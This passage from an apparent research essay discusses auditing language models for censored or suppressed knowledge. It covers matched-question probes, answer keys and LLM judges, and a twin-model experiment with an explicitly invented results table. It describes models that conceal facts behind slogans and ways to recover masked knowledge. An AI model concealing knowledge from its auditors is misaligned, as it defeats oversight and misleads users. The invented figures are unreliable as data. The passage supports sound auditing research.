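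Frank's matched questions can help an auditor find concealment without knowing what is concealed. They pair Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, for example, and the treatment of Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Every model scored as roughly neutral on the non-Chinese events, so a model that answers with slogans about the Chinese event in a pair is probably following a policy. The auditor can then question the model further on that topic, but any account it gives still needs checking against other sources.

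Researchers can measure how good an auditor is by planting a secret in a model, as Cywiński and colleagues did, and scoring the auditor's guesses against the secret. Real censorship comes with no reference answers, so researchers have to write their own.

### Who marks the answers

Casademunt and colleagues generated their answer key with GPT-4.1 mini, so it omits facts that the model rarely or never produces. A Google model checked the facts and later graded the answers, so an error it shared with GPT-4.1 mini could pass both stages.

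The facts also overlap. For the question about Liu Xiaobo's detention, one fact is that he was a main drafter of Charter 08, and another is that the authorities detained him for drafting and promoting it. A model that recalls the second needs little more knowledge to get the first, so 1,500 reference facts provide less evidence than 1,500 separate ones would. Counting facts also favors longer answers. Answers without the chat format contained the most facts, which Casademunt and colleagues attribute to their being notably longer than answers from similar techniques. But length can't explain why such answers contradicted fewer facts, so the rate of contradictions is a useful check.

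Automated judges also introduce errors. Frank had a person and several language models classify the same 96 answers, a third from unaltered models and the rest from models with a direction deleted. The person labeled 16% of the answers politically evasive, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 32% evasive and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45%. Gemini flagged nearly all the answers the person had labeled evasive, but it also flagged others, about half of which the person had labeled partly factual and a fifth accurate.

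This kind of error can hide recovery, because an intervention that turns evasive answers into partly factual ones will appear to have done nothing if the judge labels both evasive. Judges were much more reliable on simpler distinctions. When Frank merged the categories into confabulated, refused and everything else, Gemini's and Haiku's labels matched the person's on 87–90% of answers. A judge that misses few cases but flags too many is still useful for choosing which answers a person should read.

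Human raters also disagree. Frank measured agreement between two raters with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For evasion, kappa was 0.93 on the 96 answers but only 0.40 on a separate set of 128 answers in Chinese. Names and dates are safer to test than tone because raters can mark them right or wrong.

### A test that would separate the cases

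A better experiment would start with 400 real facts, such as names and dates, that are hard to guess and can't be inferred from one another. The researchers would train an original model on the full corpus and several twins on the same corpus without those facts. They would then suppress the facts in copies of the original, each by a different method. Every model would get the same elicitation. If the elicitation involves fine-tuning, the researchers would train on 200 of the facts and test on the other 200, as Deeb and Roger did.

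The numbers below are invented to show how the results might look. They give the percentage of the 200 test facts that each model states correctly.

| Effort | Original | Model A | Model B | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 80 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Most common of 100 answers | 82 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 steps of fine-tuning | 82 | 61 | 8 | 7 |
| 1,000 steps of fine-tuning | 82 | 70 | 9 | 9 |
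| Soft tokens fitted to each answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With one plain answer, models A and B look equally ignorant. To compare them at greater effort, let S be the suppressed model's score, T the twin's and O the original's. The share of the knowledge recovered is

R = (S − T) / (O − T)

After 100 steps, R is (61 − 7) / (82 − 7), or 72%, for model A and about 1% for model B. Model A's facts were masked. With soft tokens, R is undefined (0/0), so perfect scores don't show whether knowledge was recovered.

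Model B's result is consistent with removal but doesn't prove it. With 200 facts, the difference between two scores near 8% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so model B could still hold about a dozen of the facts. The spread among the twins adds to this uncertainty.

Comparison with the twin also separates recovery from inference. If written reasoning raises the twin's score from 5% to 30%, the twin has inferred the extra answers, and a suppressed model that also reaches 30% may have inferred them too.

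A set of control questions about 100 invented events would catch other errors. Each question would have an arbitrary "correct" answer that appears in no document, so a method that gets these right is supplying the answers itself. The same questions also measure how often a model confabulates. Suppose a model gives a confident account of 30% of the invented events and 80% of the events it learned about. If there was a 50% chance that it had learned about some other event, a confident account raises that chance only to 73%.

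The other set would be facts that all the models hold and nobody tried to suppress. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes how training a model on new facts can make it forget ones it already held, and measures this with a held-out set of well-known facts. The 200 training facts would be new to the twins, and to model B if removal had worked. If these models' scores on the control facts also fell sharply, their low scores on the test facts might reflect only this kind of forgetting.

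Researchers can also draw the training facts and test facts from different subjects, so that a model is less able to work out the test answers from what it was just taught. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning unlearned models on the biology they had been trained to forget also restored suppressed knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology texts teach very little about cybersecurity, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

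Part of this design works without a twin of DeepSeek-R1, which nobody outside the largest companies can build. Events after a model's release can't be in its weights. A researcher could turn off web search, use the techniques of Casademunt and colleagues to ask about Chinese politics since the model's release, and count how many facts the model gets right. Those correct answers would be guesses or inferences, and their number would roughly indicate how many of the facts recovered about Tiananmen or Falun Gong might also be guesses.
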